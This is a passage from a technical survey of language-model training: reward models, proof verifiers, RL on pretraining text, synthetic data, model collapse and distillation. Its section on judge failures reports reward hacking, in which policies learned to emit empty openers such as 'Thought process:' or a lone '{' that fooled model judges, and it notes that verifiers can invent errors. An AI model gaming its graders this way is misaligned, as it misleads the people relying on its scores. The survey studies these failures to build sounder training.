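A generative reward model writes an assessment of a response and then grades it, whereas a scalar reward model outputs only a number. The generative reward model is often separate from the model being trained. For example, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes training a smaller NVIDIA model with a generative reward model from the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra.

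For V4, DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with the policy itself, which graded responses against rubrics. Reinforcement learning trained the policy to write and to judge at the same time. This should let the judge improve as the policy does, and it avoids maintaining a second large model.

*DeepSeek-V4* claims that the model's reasoning ability makes its scoring highly robust, and that the method performs better with only a small, diverse set of human annotations. The passage making these claims doesn't compare the model with a separate judge or give the judge's accuracy, the number of annotations or the reward for good judging. V4's benchmark scores can't confirm the claims, because they reflect the whole training process.

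The model that judges an answer may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. For example, a model that incorrectly treats two drugs as safe together may recommend them and then approve the recommendation when judging it. A rubric helps only if one of its criteria covers the mistake.

### A proof grader and a check on the grader

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives much more detail about DeepSeek's system for informal proofs. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had a model write solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of the solutions, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

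A language model then learned to act as the verifier. It lists the problems in a proof and predicts the score s that the mathematicians gave. If it predicts s′, its reward is

1 − |s′ − s|

provided that the response has the right format. This reward has a loophole. A verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if it invents the error.

To close the loophole, the researchers trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, on mathematicians' scores of the verifier's assessments. The meta-verifier checks whether the errors reported in an assessment exist and justify the predicted score. The researchers multiply the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an assessment based on an invented error receives little or no reward. The average quality of the assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores were no less accurate. But the meta-verifier also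 measured that quality, so the increase partly shows that the verifier learned to get high scores from it.

The verifier then supplied rewards for a proof generator, which had to write a proof and assess it. In the reward, the proof has a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment has a weight of 0.24. The formula gives the rewards below, assuming the honest assessments are also well justified.

| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
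|---|---|---|
| Complete | calls it complete | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | admits them | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | calls it complete | at most 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | admits it | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | calls it complete | 0 |

Admitting an error therefore always pays better than hiding it, and fixing it pays better still.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find. To label each new proof, Shao and colleagues had the verifier assess it many times and the meta-verifier check any reported errors. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the assessments with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no valid error was found, it scored 1. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figure.

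The contest results are stronger evidence because mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition; the best human score that year was 90. These results took a lot of computing. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times. It then ran up to 16 rounds of revision, each producing as many as 512 new proofs.

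*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with much the same reward but left out the self-assessment part. Scores on 133 proof problems still rose quickly, so a generator can improve without it, though including it may still help.

### Rewards from ordinary text

Reinforcement learning can also use pretraining text, with the next token as the answer to check against. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason about what comes next in a passage before predicting it. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise.

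"Reinforcement Pre-Training" started with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which could already reason, and trained it to predict tokens in competition mathematics text. A small model first filtered out tokens that were easy to predict. On the hardest remaining tokens, accuracy rose from 20.4% with ordinary prediction to 23.8% after training. The score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. After further training with a verifier, the model scored 58.3% on a set of checkable questions, against 52.7% for the original model after the same training.

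The method takes a lot of compute. It makes eight attempts to predict each chosen token, and each attempt can run to about 8,000 tokens, so learning from one token of text can require generating about 64,000. An exact match is also a crude test of reasoning. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) argues that a passage usually has many valid continuations. After "She poured herself a cup of", the reward would be 0 for "coffee" if the author wrote "tea".

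NVIDIA's RLP, short for reinforcement learning pre-training, avoids the all-or-nothing reward. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a stretch of reasoning according to how much it raises the probability of the real next token:

reward = log p(next token | text so far, reasoning) − log p̄(next token | text so far)

Here p comes from the current model and p̄ from a slowly updated copy that does no reasoning. If the copy gives "tea" a probability of 0.2, the reward is 0.92 when reasoning raises it to 0.5 and −0.69 when reasoning lowers it to 0.1. The average reward equals the reduction in the usual pretraining loss.

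The researchers compared models trained with RLP to models trained with ordinary next-token prediction, then gave both the same SFT and RLVR. The scores are averages over mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Model size | Stage | Ordinary training | RLP | RLP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | before post-training | 30.9 | 36.0 | 5.2 |
| 1.7 billion | after post-training | 39.9 | 42.5 | 2.6 |
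| 12 billion | before post-training | 42.8 | 61.3 | 18.5 |
| 12 billion | after post-training | 65.3 | 68.1 | 2.8 |

In the table, the lead shrinks after post-training, especially for the larger model, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues say the gains compound. Much of the early gain probably comes from skills that post-training would have taught anyway. A lead of nearly three points is still useful if it persists at larger scale.

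RLP on 170 million tokens took as much computing as ordinary training on 6 billion. That is about 35 times as much per token, even though RLP scored only one token in each document. At equal compute, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.4 with RLP and 38.0 with ordinary training. This comparison used a curated reasoning dataset, so the advantage could differ on raw web text. In another test at equal compute, RLP scored 42.9, compared with 35.7 for Dong and colleagues' method.

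RLP uses 35 times as much computing per token as ordinary training, so applying it to the 1.9 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's mid-training would take as much computing as ordinary training on about 67 trillion tokens. It is therefore more practical for a small part of the data. Neither method appears to have public results on a model larger than 14 billion parameters.

In other versions, the model predicts longer stretches of text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) trains the model to predict whole sentences, and needs some SFT first so that the model can follow the instructions. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a model judge decides whether the generated continuation is close enough to the real one. This can give credit for a good paraphrase, but it makes the reward depend on the judge's accuracy.

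### How model judges fail

Judges can accept responses with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. Their policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarded these openers even though it had the correct answer for comparison.

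They then tested ten responses that contained no answer, including a blank space and a colon, on several judges. On questions from many subjects, the Qwen judge accepted these responses 51% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 10% of the time. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted them less than 1% of the time, although o1 accepted "Thought process:" for 10.8% of the questions in another dataset.

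Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the reference answer and the response, reduced the problem substantially. Training was the most effective remedy. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 solutions to their first sentence, labelled them wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the empty responses, and the smaller one still agreed closely with human graders.

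A policy has to produce an empty response before training can reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore estimate how often each pattern will earn a reward:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and is wrongly accepted by the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about three wrongly accepted responses per step. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach a small policy 14 such patterns, then trained it against seven judges. The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six.

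In a separate test, one judge accepted "Thought process:" for 86% of problems and a lone "{" for 69%. The policy exploited the bracket first because it produced the bracket at least 3.6 times as often as the phrase. How often the policy produces a pattern is less useful for predicting what it exploits later, since in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced the first one.

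This helps explain why Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier was easier to exploit than the less accurate model it came from. When Lyu and colleagues tested both, the fine-tuned model accepted the lone bracket for 63% of problems and the original for 13%.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, because there an accepted trick is often the only rewarded response in its group and so has a large advantage. When the patterns were not planted, the policy almost never produced them, and the control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. A developer can estimate exposure before training, but only for patterns that someone has thought to test.

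*Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers and so encourage more of them. This warning is a remark about the training setup and is not backed by a measured error rate. A rubric with specific factual criteria should reduce the influence of length and style on the judge, though a judge can still apply each criterion too generously.

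The evidence against self-judgment is clearer. Before Shao and colleagues trained their generator to assess its own work, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Training against that verifier made the self-assessments useful. When the generator chose the best of 32 attempts at each problem, its choices scored well above the average attempt. But the same verifier produced those scores, and the generator had started from the verifier's weights, so the two could share errors. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* reduced this risk by using GPT-5.5, a model from another developer, to grade its test proofs.

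## Model-written text in pretraining

A growing share of pretraining text comes from other models. Four of the *K2-Horizon* models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The K2 Team's synthetic data comes to about 10 trillion tokens, which suggests that a little under half of the training text was synthetic. Datology AI's *Eating the Rainbow* describes mixing more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens with 10 trillion from the web for Arcee AI's Trinity models. Datology sells this kind of data preparation, so the account is also an advertisement. Closed laboratories do not publish how much of their pretraining text is synthetic.

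### Why web text is not enough

The simplest way to stretch the supply of good human text is to train on it several times, but too many passes can make a model worse at predicting new text. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports that two small models trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text had their lowest loss on unseen text after about five epochs, or passes through the data. By 32 epochs, the smaller model's loss had risen from 4.97 to 7.80. The corpus was tiny, so the turning point may come later for a large one. But *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the same trade-off for Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model: one pass is too few to absorb the facts in a text, while many passes bring diminishing returns and overfitting.

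Web text also tends to state knowledge in a form that doesn't match the questions people ask. A travel blog might say, "We landed in Ulaanbaatar, at 1,350 metres, and my ears hurt more than in any other capital." A model can learn to predict that sentence without learning to answer "How high is the capital of Mongolia?"

### What the generator writes

A generator is the model that writes the synthetic text. The table shows what it might produce by each of the common methods.

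| Method | Starting point | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | the blog post | "Ulaanbaatar, the capital of Mongolia, lies about 1,350 metres above sea level." |
| Questions and answers | the blog post | "How high is Mongolia's capital? About 1,350 metres." |
| Textbook writing | the keyword "altitude" | a chapter on why air is colder higher up, with exercises |
| Mathematics | the blog post | "Air cools by 6.5 °C per 1,000 metres. How much colder is it at 1,350 metres than at sea level? 6.5 × 1.35 = 8.8 °C." |
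| Code | a function from a repository | a step-by-step account of what the function returns for a given input |

The post never mentions Mongolia. The generator added it from its own knowledge, which makes the text more useful but could just as easily have introduced an error.

Rephrasing can also lose information. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the generator rewrote web documents as Wikipedia articles, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The articles averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for documents in the source corpus. To avoid such losses, Moonshot splits a long document into segments, rewrites them in order with the earlier text as context, and joins the results.

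A model writing textbook chapters has no source document to preserve. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a study from Meta, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) took keywords from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and prompted a 7-billion-parameter model to write chapters for different audiences, with definitions, examples and exercises. The claims in these chapters can't be checked against a source text.

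Model-written mathematics can be checked more rigorously because solutions can be recalculated. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus that includes problems made from about 3,000 templates by changing the numbers and recalculating each solution. Moonshot instead rewrote good mathematical documents as study notes and translated others into English. For code, the K2 Team released 3.28 terabytes of model-written reasoning about programs and new programming tasks.

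### Seeds, prompts and filters

If a generator gets the same prompt a million times, much of its output will be similar. Most of the variety comes from seeds, the documents or topics the generator starts from. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) uses documents as seeds for reasoning and agent data, and topics as seeds for general knowledge.

SYNTH's developers started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A single large model kept producing similar questions even when they varied its instructions, so they fine-tuned a smaller model to write the questions and drew six properties at random for each one, including its difficulty, language and type of user. In a fifth of cases the right response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained only on confident answers may learn to answer everything. The process turned about 80 million tokens of seed text into almost 80 billion tokens of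 training text.

Very consistent formatting in synthetic text can be a sign that the text lacks variety. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had two generators of the same size turn web pages into word problems. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from each, all of Qwen 3's included a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still scored higher. In a larger sample of 10,000, 7,619 of Qwen's outputs began with the same word, "Problem:", whereas SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than consistent formatting, but the comparison doesn't isolate variety, since SmolLM2's own training had included rewriting tasks.

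Developers can filter out errors after generation, as Moonshot does by comparing the meaning of each rewritten passage with its source before using it. They can also train the generator itself. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for quality and for text that taught the student model something new. The paper's measure of the data's value was 79% with this training and 39% when the generator was only prompted to rephrase and reformat.

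### From Phi to Kimi K2

Microsoft's Phi models made synthetic pretraining widely known. Phi-1.5, from 2023, had 1.3 billion parameters and trained mostly on synthetic textbooks. *It's All Training* recounts that Phi-1.5 matched the scores of much larger models, but that later Phi releases brought back selected web text. Kang and colleagues note that Phi-4's developers acknowledged weak factual grounding and a higher risk of invented facts.

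In 2024, the WRAP method added model-written paraphrases of web pages to the pretraining data and kept the original pages. A summary, *Rephrasing the Web (WRAP)*, reports that training reached the same loss in about a third of the steps needed without the paraphrases. NVIDIA then applied rephrasing to two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC dataset.

Moonshot ran a test that separates the effect of new wording from that of more training. It continued training an early version of Kimi K2 on Wikipedia text in three ways, then tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

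| Versions of each text | Passes through the data | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rephrasing | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rephrasings | 1 | 28.9% |

Each fact appeared about ten times in training in every case, so the extra five points come from the wording rather than repetition. Most of the gain came from the first rephrasing, which may be why Moonshot rephrased its other large collections at most twice.

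### How much synthetic text to mix in

Kang and colleagues ran the broadest study of mixtures, with more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion training tokens. They measured loss on human-written text and fitted it to

loss = B / D^β + E

where D is the number of training tokens and B, β and E are constants. A mix of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with 5 to 10 times less training at larger data budgets. The saving looks so large partly because the curve is flat. If β were 0.3, halving the first term would take ten times as much data, so even a modest improvement in loss is worth a lot of tokens. The saving also excludes the cost of generating the text.

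Training only on rephrased text was no better than training on web text, and training only on synthetic textbooks was clearly worse. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was about 30%. High shares of synthetic text hurt larger models more than smaller ones, so these results may not hold for frontier models.

Niklaus and colleagues compared prompts for generating synthetic pretraining text. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half high-quality web text and half synthetic text from a 1-billion-parameter generator. A model trained only on that web text averaged 11.8 over 12 benchmarks, and one trained on DCLM, the best web corpus they tested, averaged 13.8.

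| Synthetic half of the mix | Origin of the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | BeyondWeb | 13.0 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases | Nemotron-CC | 13.1 |
| Continuations of the document | BeyondWeb | 13.7 |
| Questions and answers | Nemotron-CC | 14.6 |
| Tables, each with a question | new | 14.8 |
| Word problems with solutions | new | 15.3 |

Repeated runs with different random seeds varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points, so differences that small mean little. Text in the form of questions or problems did better than good web text, but plain paraphrase did not. Datology AI claims in *BeyondWeb* that its data substantially outperforms the best public datasets. The table doesn't refute that, because it covers only two of BeyondWeb's prompts, not the whole pipeline.

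The two studies disagree about the best mixture. When Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, benchmark scores peaked between 60% and 80%, at least double the 30% that Kang and colleagues found best. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study measured. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, whose questions resemble synthetic ones, while Kang and colleagues measured loss on human writing, which web text resembles. In the Niklaus study, synthetic tables raised scores on one reading comprehension test by 18.7 points but lowered scores on everyday reasoning. The paper warns against confusing better data with a better match to the benchmark's format.

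Both studies found that very large generators are unnecessary. In Meta's tests, text from an 8-billion-parameter generator was better than text from a 3-billion one, but 70 billion parameters brought no further gain. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit beyond 1 billion parameters for most prompts. They later generated 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours, whereas a 70-billion-parameter model had taken about 352,000 GPU-hours to generate an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens.

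Rephrasing can also make low-quality pages useful, which could add to the supply of training text because developers discard far more web text than they keep. Replacing half of the high-quality web text with rephrased low-quality pages raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* found that rephrasing helps less when the source is already good.

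The evidence for using no web text is less consistent. *It's All Training* compared 600-million-parameter models, each trained on roughly 155 billion tokens. The model trained on SYNTH scored 11 to 17 points higher than models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs, even after those models were fine-tuned on conversations and test questions. But in the benchmark study, a SYNTH dataset scored 10.0, below most of the web corpora. SYNTH contains questions, answers and reasoning in a fixed style, so it probably does best when the test lets the model answer in that style. *It's All Training* also leaves out DCLM and similar collections of selected web pages.

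### Model collapse

Errors might build up when models train on model-written text. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied a chain of models in which each generation trains on the output of the one before. They found that quality falls and that rare content disappears first. Their 2023 preprint introduced the term "model collapse" for this effect.

Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of real text, and the first model writes 1,000 words. The chance that the word never appears is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, a second model that copies the word frequencies in that output will never use it, and no later generation can recover it. Real language models give unseen words a small probability, so they lose rare content more slowly.

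Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the chain discards its old data at every step, which developers have no reason to do. They compared two policies in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data.

If each generation trains only on data from the previous model, it inherits that model's error and adds its own:

estimate in generation n = estimate in generation n − 1 + eₙ

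Here eₙ is the new error from random noise in generation n. These errors are independent and equally large on average, so the expected squared error after n generations is n times what it was after the first.

If every generation also keeps all the earlier data, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the total. In the simplest case, where every batch uses the same inputs, the equation becomes

estimate in generation n = estimate in generation n − 1 + eₙ / n

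The expected squared error is then the first generation's error multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) also discusses this bound for other statistical models. The table gives the squared error relative to the first generation. Its last column is for a model that instead receives a new batch of real data each time.

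| Generation | Replace the data | Accumulate the data | Accumulate real data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

After ten generations, replacing the data has multiplied the error by ten, while accumulating it has raised the error by 55%. *Context Collapse* (2026) extends the result to changing inputs and shows that it holds with probability one, not just on average. Accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit, but in this model the nine synthetic batches still raise it, whereas nine more real batches would have cut it by 90%.

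Other theorists set a stricter standard and ask whether error keeps falling as data grow. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that simply mixing real and synthetic data leaves an extra error in regression. According to *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), if a fixed share p of the data is synthetic, the error settles near

p² × (error from training on unlimited synthetic data alone)

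At a share of 30%, 9% of that error remains no matter how much data the developer adds, and at 50%, 25% remains. These results don't contradict those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who call it collapse only when error grows without limit.

Results from language-model experiments are mixed. Kang and colleagues saw no decline from rephrased text, and most of their mixtures were projected to reach a lower eventual loss than web text alone. Training on synthetic textbooks did cause the kind of damage the theory predicts. The difference makes sense because a rephrased page keeps the content of a real document. The synthetic batches in the regression model add nothing new except noise, but a language-model generator may have learned from text that the student never sees, and filters can remove its worst output. Kang and colleagues tested only one round of synthetic training, so their results can't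 rule out a slow decline over many generations.

### What developers do about it

Developers do not control all the synthetic text they use, since new web crawls contain pages that other people's models wrote. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek removed web content that programs had generated in batches or from templates, citing the risk of model collapse. DeepSeek does not report how much it removed or what difference this made.

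Developers usually mix human writing with the synthetic text they generate. Niklaus and colleagues found that this helped with all four of their new formats, with gains ranging from 0.1 points for word problems to 2.0 for tutorials. Keeping earlier synthetic text can also help. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data* improved its generator over several rounds and found that training only on the latest round's output lowered the measured value of the data by 22%.

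The right data mixture for a frontier model remains uncertain because a full-scale run is too expensive to repeat with different mixtures. The K2 Team used small experiments to predict benchmark scores at full scale, then chose its mixture based on those predictions rather than the small models' own scores. This led the team to use more web text.

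## Learning from model-written solutions: filtering and distillation

A verifier can automatically check a model's solution to a maths problem or a coding task, which is hard to do for a rewritten web page. Developers therefore collect model-written solutions, filter them and use them to train either the model that wrote them or a different one.

### Rejection sampling and expert iteration

In rejection sampling, the developer samples many solutions to each problem, discards those the verifier rejects, and fine-tunes the model on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction. Expert iteration repeats the cycle with the improved model, which may solve some problems it always failed before. STaR (2022) was an early example.

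The method can tolerate a surprisingly poor training set. Take the earlier verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, on a problem the model solves in 2% of its attempts. Only 27% of the accepted solutions are correct, but a model that reproduced them in the same proportions would improve from 2% to 27%. Each round changes the odds of a correct answer as follows:

odds after the round = odds before × (TPR / FPR)

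In this example, the odds of a correct answer rise 18-fold each round, so the success rate goes from 2% to 27%, then 87%, then 99%. This assumes perfect imitation and random verifier errors. A wrong answer that the verifier always accepts would become more common relative to correct answers, because the verifier rejects a tenth of the correct ones.

Rejection sampling is closely related to reinforcement learning. Without a baseline, the policy gradient is the average of R(o) × ∇log π(o). If R is 1 for accepted solutions and 0 for failures, only the accepted solutions contribute, each with the same weight. SFT on the accepted solutions uses the same gradient, so the two methods' first updates point in the same direction on average.

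The weighting changes if the developer keeps the same number of accepted solutions for every problem. For a problem with pass rate p, the average over accepted solutions is

∇p / p = ∇log p

The same gain in pass rate then counts 25 times as much on a problem at 2% as on one at 50%.

Ignoring failures makes the updates noisier. If seven of eight attempts succeed, a baseline gives the one failure as much weight as the seven successes combined. Rejection sampling discards the failure and reinforces seven solutions the model produces routinely. Rejection sampling also keeps training on the old solutions after the model has changed, so the model gets no feedback on its new mistakes until the next round.

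In return, the developer can use ordinary SFT software, without clipping or probability ratios, and can filter solutions for readability or language as well as correctness. The solutions can also come from a stronger model.

### Learning from R1's solutions

DeepSeek also trained several smaller Qwen and Llama models on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's second SFT stage, most of which were solutions that had passed rejection sampling. The smaller models received no reinforcement learning.

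DeepSeek also compared this distillation with direct reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The distilled model scored about 73% on AIME 2024, while reinforcement learning reached 47%, and only 50% with DAPO's later improvements. A likely reason is that a smaller model rarely produces a long, successful chain of reasoning, so reinforcement learning has few successes to reinforce. R1's solutions supply examples of such reasoning. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1, and a developer can still apply reinforcement learning after distillation. Open collections of reasoning traces, such as OpenThoughts, have since let groups without a strong reasoning model of their own use the method.

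Developers now also include model-written solutions and agent sessions in mid-training data, as with K2-Horizon and Qwen3-Coder-Next. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which adding a small, high-quality reasoning dataset before SFT and RLVR brought substantial gains, especially in mathematics. It notes that some of these experiments covered only small datasets and narrow tasks.

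### What the earlier stages must supply

Outsiders can't easily tell what reinforcement learning adds to a commercial model, because they don't know which skills its pretraining data covered. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the training data themselves. Their arithmetic word problems vary in the number of operations, which determines the difficulty, and in the setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. A solution counts as correct only if every step and the final answer are right. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens.

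In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, improved the model's performance on those problems and on harder ones with 15 to 20. The share of problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by up to 42%. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard for the base model. This supports the rule of thumb among Barber and Denain's interviewees that training tasks should be hard but solvable.

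The second experiment tested whether a skill transfers to an unfamiliar setting. During pretraining, the models practised problems of every length in one setting but saw only the simplest, two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then covered both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skill to it. At 1%, they learned to solve even its 20-operation problems. Pretraining therefore had to introduce a setting's basic vocabulary and operations before reinforcement learning could teach the models to combine them.

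Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed compute budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. They counted one reinforcement learning problem, with six rollouts of 2,048 tokens, as equal to 20,480 tokens of mid-training. For problems in the same range, first-attempt accuracy was highest when 80% of the budget went to mid-training. Harder problems benefited from more reinforcement learning, but combining the two still beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest ones.

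These models are tiny and do only arithmetic, so the 1% threshold can't be used to set the mix of a real corpus. The broader result has some support from ordinary models. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which Llama models, which usually respond less well to reinforcement learning than Qwen models, caught up with stronger Qwen models after mid-training on structured reasoning.

### On-policy distillation

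Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions shares a weakness with next-token pretraining: the student gets little practice in recovering from its own errors.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text instead. In each step, the student writes a response to a prompt. The teacher then reads the response and, at every position, computes the probability that it would have given to each possible next token. Finally, an update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. At each position, the student minimises the reverse KL divergence

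D(student ‖ teacher) = Σ π_S(v) × log( π_S(v) / π_T(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and π_S(v) and π_T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give it after the same preceding text. The full loss adds up these divergences over the response and averages them over the student's responses.

The divergence is "reverse" because it weights the differences by the student's probabilities. *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that this makes it mode-seeking, meaning that it penalises the student for choosing tokens that the teacher avoids, but only slightly for dropping some of the teacher's options. Suppose the teacher gives two good openings probabilities of 0.5 and 0.499, and a bad one 0.001. A student that always uses the first opening has a divergence of 0.69. A student that splits its choices evenly between the first and the bad one has a divergence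 of 3.1. The method therefore suits tasks where one good approach is enough, but it can reduce variety.

A cheaper version looks only at the token y that the student actually wrote and gives it the advantage

A = log π_T(y) − log π_S(y)

The log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's replaces the verifier-based advantage in the policy gradient. Suppose the student working on the calendar bug stops after turn 5, before running the full tests. GRPO would penalise the useful search and the correct first edit as much as the early stop. A teacher that would normally run the tests might give "stop" a probability of 0.02 where the student gave it 0.6. That token's advantage is then −3.4, while the search's is near zero if both models give it similar probabilities.

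Because the teacher scores each token, a rollout of 2,000 tokens provides 2,000 scores instead of one, even if every attempt at the problem fails. But *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that these scores measure agreement with the teacher's local preference, not whether the answer is correct. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that the teacher must score text the student wrote, so developers need to test how reliable its scores are on such text.

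*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) distinguishes three versions by how much of the teacher's distribution they use. The table assumes a 128,000-token vocabulary, like DeepSeek-V4's, and a 2,000-token response.

| Version | Tokens compared at each position | Teacher probabilities per response |
|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | all 128,000 | 256 million |
| Top-k, with k = 16 | the 16 that the student finds likeliest | 32,000 |
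| Sampled token | the one that the student wrote | 2,000 |

The sampled-token version is the most common. Its gradient is right on average but noisy, because a single token represents the whole distribution. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) used the middle option with k = 16, which drops the unlikely tokens.

The teacher can score a finished response in one pass, which is much faster than writing it token by token. But on-policy distillation uses less compute than reinforcement learning mainly because it needs fewer rollouts. In 2025, the Qwen Team compared the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already trained on teacher-written solutions. On-policy distillation reached higher mathematics scores with about a tenth of the GPU hours. That figure excludes training the teacher, which often requires reinforcement learning itself.

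### How DeepSeek-V4 combined its specialists

DeepSeek instead used on-policy distillation to combine strong teachers it already had. A single reinforcement learning run on mathematics, coding and other domains can improve one skill at the expense of another. DeepSeek-V3.2 nevertheless included such a mixed stage. For V4, DeepSeek kept most of the V3.2 pipeline but replaced this stage entirely with on-policy distillation.

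Besides the specialists for each domain, which went through SFT and then GRPO, DeepSeek trained specialists for different amounts of reasoning, by varying the length penalty and the maximum context during reinforcement learning. More than ten of these models became teachers for one student, which minimised

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ × D(student ‖ specialist i)

on its own responses, where wᵢ is the weight of specialist i.

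If several teachers score the same response, the student learns a compromise between them. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the ideal student gives each response a probability proportional to the weighted product of the teachers' probabilities. Suppose a response is a single token and there are three candidates. One teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, and a second, equally weighted teacher gives them 0.001, 0.399 and 0.6. The ideal student outputs the second token 89% of the time, although each teacher gives another token a higher probability.

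A developer can avoid such compromises by sending each prompt to a single teacher, as *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the weighted sum but also states that the student follows the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the coding specialist on code. DeepSeek sorts the training samples by teacher, which suggests that each sample has only one teacher.

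DeepSeek rejected the sampled-token version because its noisy gradients often made training unstable. It used probabilities over the full vocabulary instead. Storing these for more than ten teachers was impractical even on disk, so DeepSeek stored the output of each teacher's last hidden layer and recomputed the probabilities during training. In the larger V4 model, this layer has 7,168 values per token, about one-eighteenth of the vocabulary size.

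The final model reproduces several distinct behaviours. On a February 2026 mathematics competition, the larger V4 model scored 31.7% without extended reasoning, 94.0% in high-effort mode and 95.2% in maximum mode. Part of this range comes from the evaluation, which allowed 8,000 tokens of context in the first mode and 384,000 in the last. On SWE-bench Verified, the same modes scored 73.6%, 79.4% and 80.6%.

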